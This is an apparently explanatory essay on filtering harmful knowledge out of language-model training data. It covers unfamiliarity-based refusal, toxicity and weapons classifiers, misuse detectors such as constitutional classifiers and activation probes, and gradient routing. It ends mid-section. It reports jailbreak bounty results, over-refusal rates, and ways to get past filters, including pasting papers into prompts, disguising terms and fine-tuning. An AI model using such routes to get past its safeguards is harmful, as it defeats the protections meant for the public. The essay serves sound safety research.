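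A model can also recognise harm without readily producing it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched off a tiny fraction of the parameters in ordinary models. This sharply reduced harmful answers, but the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Those models had presumably been trained on plenty of harmful text, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise harm without it.

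### A nerve agent and a vaccine

When a developer wants a model to refuse a whole subject, the model only needs to detect unfamiliar material. Suppose a developer removes the chemistry of nerve agents from the training data, then trains the model to refuse all questions about it. If a user asks how to keep a particular agent stable in storage, the model refuses because the agent's name and the technical terms are unfamiliar. The user's purpose doesn't matter, because the developer has decided that nobody should get an answer. A student who asks how an antidote works may get the same refusal, which many developers would accept.

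Suppose the developer also removes virology, to be safe. A nurse asks why the weakened virus in a vaccine can't easily regain its ability to cause disease. Another user asks how to make it do so. Both questions are full of words the model has never trained on, and in that respect they look the same. If the developer has trained the model to refuse questions about unfamiliar biology, it refuses both, including the nurse's; otherwise it tries to answer both.

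This may not matter much for safety at first, because the model knows too little virology to help the second user. But that user can paste a research paper into the prompt, which made up for most of the missing knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. The model could then help with the harmful request and would have little basis for telling it from the nurse's. It might still recognise the second user's intent from everyday language, since a filtered model knows what it means to want to make people ill, but an attacker can easily leave such language out.

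Scam emails and disguised malicious code are even harder to detect because they may contain nothing unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford's positive results therefore apply best to technical subjects with their own vocabulary, and give no reason to expect that a model trained without scams would recognise one. Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer cares about how a model uses the knowledge as well as whether it has it.

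### What the tests left out

The test questions in these experiments were not disguised. They were questions that people commonly type into a search engine, and most name a disease or a symptom. A malicious user could describe a pathogen in everyday words, or give it a code name and explain it in the prompt. If the model refuses because the words are unfamiliar, it might not refuse a question without unfamiliar words. But such a question might also be too vague to get a useful answer from a filtered model, so it isn't obvious whether the disguise would help the user.

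The explanation also predicts false alarms. A model that has learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects might refuse questions about an obscure sport or a product launched after its training. Rathi and Radford's ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this problem, because they came from a general set of instructions and mostly concerned things the models had read about. A better test would remove both medicine and a harmless subject such as astronomy from the training data, train the model to refuse medical questions, and then ask it about planets. A refusal would mean the model was reacting to unfamiliarity, while an answer, however bad, would mean it had learned something about medicine in particular.

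They also didn't report refusal rates for biology questions, where over-refusal would do the most damage because biology is the neighbouring subject that the filter was supposed to preserve.

Refusals based on unfamiliarity may also be easy to remove. Fine-tuning on medical papers makes medical words familiar, so using it to restore the filtered knowledge could also weaken the refusals. This would matter most for open-weight models.

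The largest model in the recognition tests had 1.8 billion parameters, and much larger models could do better or worse. The shrinking gap in the probe test is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past the filter. The subject would then no longer be unfamiliar to the model. It is also unclear how far the scaling results extend beyond text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this an open question for models trained on biological sequences, some of whose developers already leave out viral data.

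The later papers that build on this work have mostly measured knowledge and how quickly it returns. Glarou and Jaggi tested neither refusal nor recognition in their main experiments, though their method would be an interesting case to test. A suppressed model sees medical text during pretraining, but is trained only to get worse at predicting it. That might leave the model with a clear internal marker for medicine, or it might disrupt the information a probe would need to detect it.

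Marosi and Antal's chess models come closer to a recognition test. When a player's king is in check, most moves become illegal, so the player has to notice the check before choosing a move. Marosi and Antal trained a 64-million-parameter model on games that included replies to check, but did not train it to predict those replies, as in loss masking. The model gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Among legal replies, its top choice matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model.

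So this model could mostly choose the right moves, but it lacked the habit of treating check as a special situation. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal, it began to learn this within the first million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model needs. Chess is very different from virology, and recognising check is part of the withheld skill, whereas recognising malice isn't part of knowing biology. Still, the result should worry a developer who relies on loss masking, because the model kept most of the ability but stopped recognising when the situation required something different, which is the opposite of what safety requires.

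## The earlier models that decide what is harmful

One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Developers therefore use an earlier model to do the filtering. To separate harmful text from harmless text, that model has to contain some of the knowledge of harm that developers want to keep out of the new one.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

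The simplest filters contain very little of this knowledge. The makers of C4, the web corpus from the toxicity experiments, discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) trace the list to a search engine, which used it to keep such words out of autocomplete suggestions. They sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% of the pages were in the 16 largely sexual groups, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

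The choice of list also determines which harms a filter finds. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over the same web text. One list's most frequent matches were all sexual or vulgar words, while the other's included "slave" and "blacks" but also "married to" and "of white".

A language model can take context into account. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered web text, then wrote "trigger phrases", short statements typical of racist or nationalist propaganda. They added a trigger phrase t to the opening of each document d and calculated

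log p(t | d)

A document's score on a trigger phrase is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the phrase as a continuation of the document. A racist slogan is more likely to follow a white supremacist essay than a recipe, so the essay scores higher. After applying a word list, the researchers removed every document that scored above −4.0 on any trigger phrase, which left a corpus 3.7% smaller than the original.

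This method works only if the model has already learned what racist text looks like. Ngo and colleagues found that smaller models, with 128 million and 355 million parameters, did not reliably identify text related to the trigger phrases. They also warn that the method may miss harmful text about events that happened after the model was trained.

Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample of the results. Of the documents marked for removal, 9.4% were harmful and 83.2% were harmless. Another 5.9% described or argued against harmful views, and a model could learn to recognise those views from such text. Only 0.7% of the documents marked to be kept were harmful, so harmful text was about 14 times as common among the documents marked for removal. New models trained on the filtered corpus wrote less toxic text than a model trained on everything, but did slightly worse on standard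 language tests.

Later filters often learn from labelled examples, which a larger language model can supply. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (*Towards Safer Pretraining*, 2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort web pages into three classes. "Toxic" pages promote a harm, "topical" pages discuss one neutrally, as an encyclopaedia article on riots does, and the rest are safe. They ran the prompt on 3 million pages and used about 250,000 of the results to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a large corpus.

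They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1, and one with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 0.72. HarmFormer scored 0.85 on toxic pages overall and 0.91 on sexual content, but only 0.51 on hate and violence. It missed more than half of the toxic pages in that category. Most of its false alarms were news reports that quoted hateful statements or described violence without endorsing them.

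Even the 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels rather than with people's. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o scored 0.83 with the same prompt, and HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o's wrong labels as well as its correct ones. The prompt scored only 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model. Mendu and colleagues had expected this because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4o.

Safety training can also interfere with labelling. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) compared how three models labelled toxicity in old books and newspapers. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to rate texts as more toxic than people did, while GPT-3.5 tended to rate them as less toxic. The researchers chose Llama 3.1, but based that choice on a very small set of texts rated by people.

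### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had no labelled documents to test a filter on. They report trying six classification methods but list five, two of which have two versions.

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
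| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Compares the document with written rules about weapons content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well a weapons specialist and an ordinary model predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Weighs the words and word pairs in the document | A very cheap text classifier |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed weapons-related names occur | Plain text search |

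Holdout loss is the clearest example of a filtering method that depends on harmful knowledge. To keep weapons knowledge out of one model, the researchers deliberately concentrated it in a second, "canary" model, either by fine-tuning the canary on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. They counted a document as harmful if the canary predicted it much better than the ordinary model did.

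Models also wrote the test documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A "helpful-only" version of it, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the weapons-related benchmark whose biology part EleutherAI also used.

The best prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, and the fine-tuned classifier had 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, which was meant to lower the trained model's score on weapons questions but raised it slightly. They suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may be a poor way to define harm. Adding the list of names made no consistent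 difference.

The team then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew on a larger pool of documents so that both had the same number of examples. A stricter threshold removed more weapons knowledge, but if they made it too strict, the model mainly lost ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the reduction in above-chance accuracy was

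(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The scores in mathematics were too noisy to show a clear effect.

The 33% reduction is a drop of only about 3 points, because the unfiltered model scored just 8.7 points above chance. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if both are off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The team also used WMDP both to make the harmful test documents and to test the finished models, so the filter may work better on that benchmark than on weapons knowledge in general. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had flagged them correctly, but this doesn't show how much harmful material it missed.

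### How an accurate classifier discards mostly harmless text

A classifier that does well in a test can have low precision on a real corpus, because harmful documents are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of one million documents is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 10,940 documents, of which only 950, or about 9%, would be harmful.

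| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven discarded documents are harmless. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97, compared with an F1 score of 0.16 on this corpus. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.1%.

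Precision this low may be acceptable, because the filter discards only 1% of the harmless documents and a developer can usually replace them. The loss matters more if the false alarms all come from one subject, such as virology, or one group of people.

The 50 harmful documents that get through are harder to deal with because nobody knows which they are. *No Safe Dose* (2026) likewise notes that an image generator's "0%" harmful training set is 0% only according to the classifier that built it. In that study, models trained on such sets still produced some unsafe images, although the researchers argue that images missed by the filter were not the cause.

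### Whose writing the filters remove

C4's word list discarded some groups' writing much more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model may misclassify the dialect of pages longer than a tweet, but it would have to misclassify a great many to explain a gap that large.

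The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In small samples of discarded pages, 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about marriage and dating.

This loss could weaken a model's ability to detect abuse. A word that is a slur from a stranger may be friendly between members of the group it refers to, and a model needs examples of such conversations in its training data to distinguish the two uses. If a filter removes them, the model may flag harmless messages in the group's dialect and miss abuse that avoids the usual slurs. Dodge and colleagues expect models to do worse on text by and about these groups, but they did not train models to measure this.

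Trained classifiers make smaller errors of the same sort. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often filters removed sentences that named real people. One classifier removed 0.89% of the mentions of Western women and 0.21% of those of Western men, while Perspective removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. Some of the gap between women and men reflects the kind of content the filters were meant to remove, because the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged, and one flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged as harmful.

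Classifiers make different mistakes on old writing. Arnett and colleagues applied a classifier trained on modern web text to historical documents. It gave higher toxicity scores to text that had many capital letters or contained words such as "fear" and "army". An ordinary newspaper report of a battle could easily have all of these.

The mistakes in all these filters were accidental, but someone could also remove material deliberately for political reasons. Ngo and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could write trigger phrases to find and delete opposing views. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) adds that filtering or manipulating public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A developer who downloads a filtered corpus accepts the judgements of whoever built the filter, and many developers no longer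 publish enough about their filters for outsiders to check them.

### Small classifiers and wrong labels

A filter that removes individual words needs a label for every word, and nobody had such labels for medicine. Rathi and Radford made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model. Claude models described the features and identified about 600 as medical. A token (a word or part of one) counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or activated at least one and was next to another medical token.

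This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they trained classifiers that use less compute to reproduce the labels. Each is a linear probe on the activations of a small language model. The table gives their F1 scores on a mixture of academic papers and web pages, and on web pages alone.

| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1, mixed text | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
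| Model trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two models reading in opposite directions | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, larger | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Reading in both directions helps because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is medicine or computing. Rathi and Radford also credit the medical papers, but adding them raised one score slightly and lowered the other. The final pair of models is larger in total than ModernBERT-large, but the pair with 61 million parameters each had already beaten it at less than a third of its size. A developer can therefore filter with a small model if a more capable one has supplied the labels.

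Rathi and Radford tested how much wrong labels matter by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels. That classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though the loss in effectiveness levelled off as errors became more common.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of other text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better for larger models, but stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything, so a developer would need extra training to make up for the classifier's mistakes.

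Random flips are also an imperfect model of real mistakes. A filter that misses one medical word in ten leaves scattered fragments of every topic, while a filter with the same overall error rate that fails on one kind of document, such as forum posts in slang, may leave a whole topic intact.

The researchers also tested whether a classifier can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. They used a weak classifier, built on models of 13 million parameters, to label text for a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both labelled individual tokens, but did worse when both labelled whole documents, possibly because a document contains hundreds of tokens, so wrong token labels have more chance to cancel out. Token-level classifiers also worked nearly as well when Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled only whole sentences or documents, which helps with subjects that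 lack a good sparse autoencoder.

### When the labeller is no smarter than the model

Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. Claude Sonnet 4 could easily identify medical content in the training text of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a labelling model with such a large advantage gets harder to find as the trained model grows, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no better model to do the labelling.

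This may not matter much for many subjects. A labeller that can recognise a paper about enhancing viruses will still be able to do so when a stronger model appears. HarmFormer's errors also came from judging intent in news reports, which is hard regardless of the size of the model that will train on the reports.

The gap matters more for text whose danger isn't obvious from its subject. Filters select text about harmful topics, while the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at causing harm. Rathi and Radford point out that these can differ, and Glarou and Jaggi describe even refined filters as only a proxy for what a model will learn. A stronger model might combine a paper on spraying crops with one on drying milk and learn something about spreading a pathogen. Nothing in either paper would lead a weaker labeller to flag it, and removing all such papers would remove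 a lot of ordinary engineering text.

The improvement on weak labels is somewhat promising, but Rathi and Radford showed it only for very small classifiers on an easy subject. They suggest two alternatives that rely less on an outside labeller. A developer could estimate directly which training examples improve a harmful skill, whatever their subject, or train the model to store what it learns about a subject in a small set of parameters and then delete those parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the second approach produces two models from one training run, so the developer can make the full one available to trusted users. Both approaches still need some examples of the harm to start from.

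### Is the dependence a paradox?

One model labels the harmful text, and a different model is trained on what remains after filtering. The labeller is trained first and can learn from text that still contains the harmful material, so filtering doesn't defeat itself by removing what the labeller needs. It requires only that at least one model can recognize the harm, and that its owner controls who can use it.

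The filter may contain little that an attacker could use. Rathi and Radford's final classifier scores how medical each word on a page is, but it can't explain how to treat anyone. It learned from larger models to recognise medical text without acquiring most of their knowledge. At least for subjects with their own vocabulary, this also weakens the second premise of the objection to filtering, that recognising a harm requires the knowledge the filter removes.

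The materials used to build the filter are more dangerous. Anthropic's helpful-only model would answer questions that the public version refuses, and the company's canary models specialised in weapons text. A developer who keeps the discarded documents also has a collection that an attacker would otherwise have to assemble. Filtering therefore doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from the developer's own computers, and may concentrate it there. It does reduce how many people can reach that knowledge, which is a gain if the developer's security is good.

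Developers of open-weight models have less control over the labeller. Some filter their data with open models such as Llama, which adds no new danger because anyone can already download them. This is acceptable for biology that those models already know. But if a dangerous technique were discovered next year, someone would have to train a new labeller on it and keep that model private.

Someone also has to keep the classifiers that label harmful material up to date. A classifier trained on old fraudulent emails may not recognise a new scam, and the same is true of new slurs and malware. If every developer filtered out all such material and kept no unfiltered model, their classifiers would gradually become outdated. A few well-guarded models that keep learning from new harmful text would prevent this, but smaller developers would then depend on those models' owners for labels.

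## Keeping detection in a separate model

A developer who filters training data with a private model trained on the dangerous subject can also use such a model as a detector after releasing the public model. The detector reads the requests to the public model and its answers, while the public model is never trained on the subject. If this works, the public model doesn't have to recognise harm itself.

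### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such a detector. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of what the detector should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples to add variety, and fine-tune language models on them. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

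The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the whole request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

In automated tests using jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%.

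Sharma and colleagues' best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so Anthropic had not yet shown that one system could resist attacks this well while refusing few harmless requests.

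### A cheaper successor

Further testing found weaknesses in judging requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. For example, a polite letter giving a supplier's new bank details looks harmless unless it is read with the user's request for help impersonating the supplier.

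This classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design. To save money, the team put a cheap classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms because the expensive one checks flagged exchanges before any are refused. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations.

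The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Running cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
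| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new techniques explain little of that difference. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts and one in the final system in 198,000. These counts are so small that the difference in robustness could easily be chance.

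No attacker found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system in about 1,700 hours. With substantial effort, experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the two-stage system that had no probe. A detector of this kind makes misuse much harder but doesn't rule it out, which is a reason to also filter harmful material from the training data of the model behind it.

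### Detectors that read the main model's activations

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

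Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole conversation but the probe has to score it token by token. A conversation about making a nerve agent might open with a harmless question about laboratory glassware. If the researchers trained the probe to call every token in that conversation harmful, it would learn to suspect glassware. They therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and give the error at each position t the weight

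wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score, which is higher when the probe detects more harm, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. With τ = 1 and only two positions, scored 0 and 3, the second position would get about 95% of the weight. The probe is then penalized only slightly for treating the glassware question as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

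On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks. It nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

Google DeepMind has applied the same idea to computer security, where malicious requests closely resemble those of defenders and ordinary programmers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes were about as accurate as the same model prompted to judge the requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

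Kramár and colleagues also tried letting the probe settle the clear cases and asking a language model about the rest. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed the detectors Google now runs on Gemini. The researchers warn that probes perform poorly on kinds of input they were not trained on, and that their own techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

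### A probe on a model that never learned the subject

Filtering the main model's training data doesn't affect a separate classifier, because the classifier has its own weights. But a probe uses only the main model's activations. If that model never learned how routine virology differs from work on making a virus more dangerous, its activations may not reflect the difference.

The closest published test of this seems to be Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, which didn't involve misuse. Their probes distinguished medical text from other text almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, but on token-filtered models they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A misuse detector mostly needs to make distinctions within a subject. For example, Anthropic's constitution separates allowed from disallowed material within chemistry, and Google's probes have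 to distinguish attackers from defenders who use the same vocabulary. A probe on a filtered model might therefore identify the subject of a text but fail to detect that the text is dangerous.

A developer could work around this by using the probe for an easier task. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage only determines whether an exchange is about biology. A probe on a filtered model could probably do that, and a separate classifier trained on the subject could then make the harder judgement.

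More harmless exchanges would reach the second stage, which accounts for nearly all of the cost. In Anthropic's final system, about 5.5% of traffic gets that far. If a less discerning probe passed on twice as much, the running cost would rise from 3.5 to about 7 on the scale in the table, which is still very cheap. The developer would also have to change how the system reaches its final score, currently

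z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This formula gives the probe more than half the say, which makes little sense if the probe can detect only the topic.

A weaker probe also matters less if the model has little harmful knowledge to reveal. Rathi and Radford expect, but did not test, that an advanced filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it never learned, giving detectors more written reasoning to examine. The harder case is a user who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, but a separate classifier can then check that technical text.

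### How much harm a detector has to see

Older research supports training detectors on large amounts of harmful text. HateBERT (2021), a general model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, detected abuse better than the original model. DarkBERT (2023) was trained further on pages from the dark web, and its developers found that it beat general models at tasks such as spotting the sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data.

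The newer detectors rely more on labelled examples than on raw harmful text, and adding more examples seems to stop helping at some point. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that using more did not help. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes needed several kinds of training data to work well on new kinds of input.

Neither result shows that a detector can work without knowledge of harm. Anthropic builds its classifiers by fine-tuning small Claude models, which have already been trained on a large amount of text, and the fine-tuning examples come from a model that will write harmful answers. A developer who filters training data would therefore have to keep at least one small unfiltered model to build detectors from.

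### A full version for vetted users

Rathi and Radford, like O'Brien, suggest that companies with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They argue that this would not require training two models from scratch, because the developer could train the filtered version first and then add the dual-use material.

Their evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from finding that a filter works far less well if it starts late. The proposal reverses that order and adds the medical text at the end, which the experiment didn't test. Their fine-tuning attacks are more relevant, since they show that a filtered model can catch up with the baseline at predicting medical articles after relatively little extra training. But a scientist needs a model that can reason about medicine, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues,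 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models may learn less from material added after pretraining.

Rathi and Radford also expect the extra training to be fairly easy for the developer and hard for an attacker. With a closed model, this is mostly because the developer controls who can train it. With an open-weight model, both would do the same training, and the developer's main advantage would be already having the removed documents.

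### Storing a subject in removable parts

Another approach, gradient routing, produces both versions in a single training run. Ordinarily, each training example can adjust any of a model's weights. Gradient routing limits which weights each example can adjust, so that the model stores what it learns about a chosen subject in known weights, which the developer can later delete.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first show this with handwritten digits in *Gradient Routing*. Their network compresses each image into 32 numbers, then redraws the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

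Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a language model. Other words that they had not routed, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became closely associated with that dimension. This effect, which they call absorption, could make up for labelling mistakes, because a harmful document that the classifier misses may still be stored mostly in the part the developer plans to delete. When they had labels for only some of the text they wanted a small model to forget, routing removed the subject better than filtering did.

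Shilov and colleagues developed the method further, using biology as the subject to remove. They reserve a small share of the model's weights for biology and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology can adjust only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as other subjects trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to manage without them.
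- The remaining text, which may include unrecognised biology, can adjust all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to get the public version and keeps a copy of the full one.

To measure absorption, researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering, everything the filter misses counts as leakage. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

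They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the loss in each subject as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could do as well with 5% of the training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
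| Delete the reserved weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the baseline on general knowledge because the compute freed by filtering was used to train them on it. Deletion removed the most biology and damaged related subjects less than the broad filter did. But it damaged them much more than the narrow filter, which removed nearly as much biology. The case for localisation is therefore strongest where labels are poor. Deletion was about as hard to undo by fine-tuning as filtering was, taking 92 million biology tokens, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter and 92 million for the broad one.

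The full version was disappointing because it had an 85% penalty on biology even before deletion, so a vetted biologist would have gained little from it. A looser setting, which reserved more weights and let biology text adjust some shared ones, cut this penalty to 30%, but the public version then kept more biology, with a penalty of 88%. So far, neither setting gives both a full version that performs well on biology and the public version that retains the least of it. These are early results from very small models, and they measure only how well a model predicts text.

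A good full version of the model could also serve as the detector, since it would contain the knowledge the public version lacks and would need no separate training run. Running it on every exchange would be expensive; Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring with an equally capable model can double the cost. The developer could instead run it only on exchanges that a cheaper detector has flagged.

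### Tiers that rest on safeguards

A provider can also offer two levels of access to one unfiltered model by putting strict detectors between the model and the public and relaxing them for vetted users. This suits computer security, where filtering the training data could easily damage the model's ordinary programming skills. A hospital's security team could get help testing its own network on the day the provider approves its application, and the provider could tighten or loosen the rules at any time.

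The disadvantage is that anyone who gets past the detector or steals the weights reaches a model with full knowledge of the subject. With a filtered public version, getting past the detector gives them much less. Both arrangements depend on the provider vetting people well, and in both, anyone who steals a vetted user's password can use the full version.

The better choice therefore depends on how much the public would lose through filtering. Few people need to know in detail how to enhance a pathogen, so the public loses little if its version of the model is filtered. Adjustable safeguards are more attractive for software vulnerabilities, which many programmers need to understand, even though more damage would follow if the safeguards failed.

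### Models that run without the detector

None of these detectors stops someone who downloads an open-weight model. The developer can include a probe with the download but can't make anyone use it. A developer could still release the filtered version openly and keep the full version private, but nobody would be monitoring for users who fine-tune the open model on the removed subject or paste in the research papers that were filtered out of its training data.

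Misuse detectors also don't help the bookkeeper with the suspicious invoice, because they are designed to flag users who want to cause harm, and the bookkeeper only wants to know whether an email is genuine. A separate fraud detector could classify the email and add the result to the model's prompt, but a model with no knowledge of payment fraud might do poorly at explaining the result or suggesting what to check.

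Users of an open-weight model can remove a detector that restrains them, but they have good reason to keep one that protects them, as the bookkeeper does with a fraud detector. A small company that runs an open model on its own computers could install a fraud detector beside it, provided that somebody trains one on current scams and makes it available.

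## Whether filtering gives competitors an advantage

The last part of the objection to filtering is that a developer who filters may lose ground to one who doesn't. Customers might prefer a rival's model because it can do more. Those who stay might be easier to attack because their model was trained on less material about attacks. Attackers might also use the rival's model, in which case the filter would put the developer at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. These claims need separate evidence.

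### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best available test case, because the company published a score for a version without the filter. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot built by training an earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a close reading of the company's announcement, reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training.

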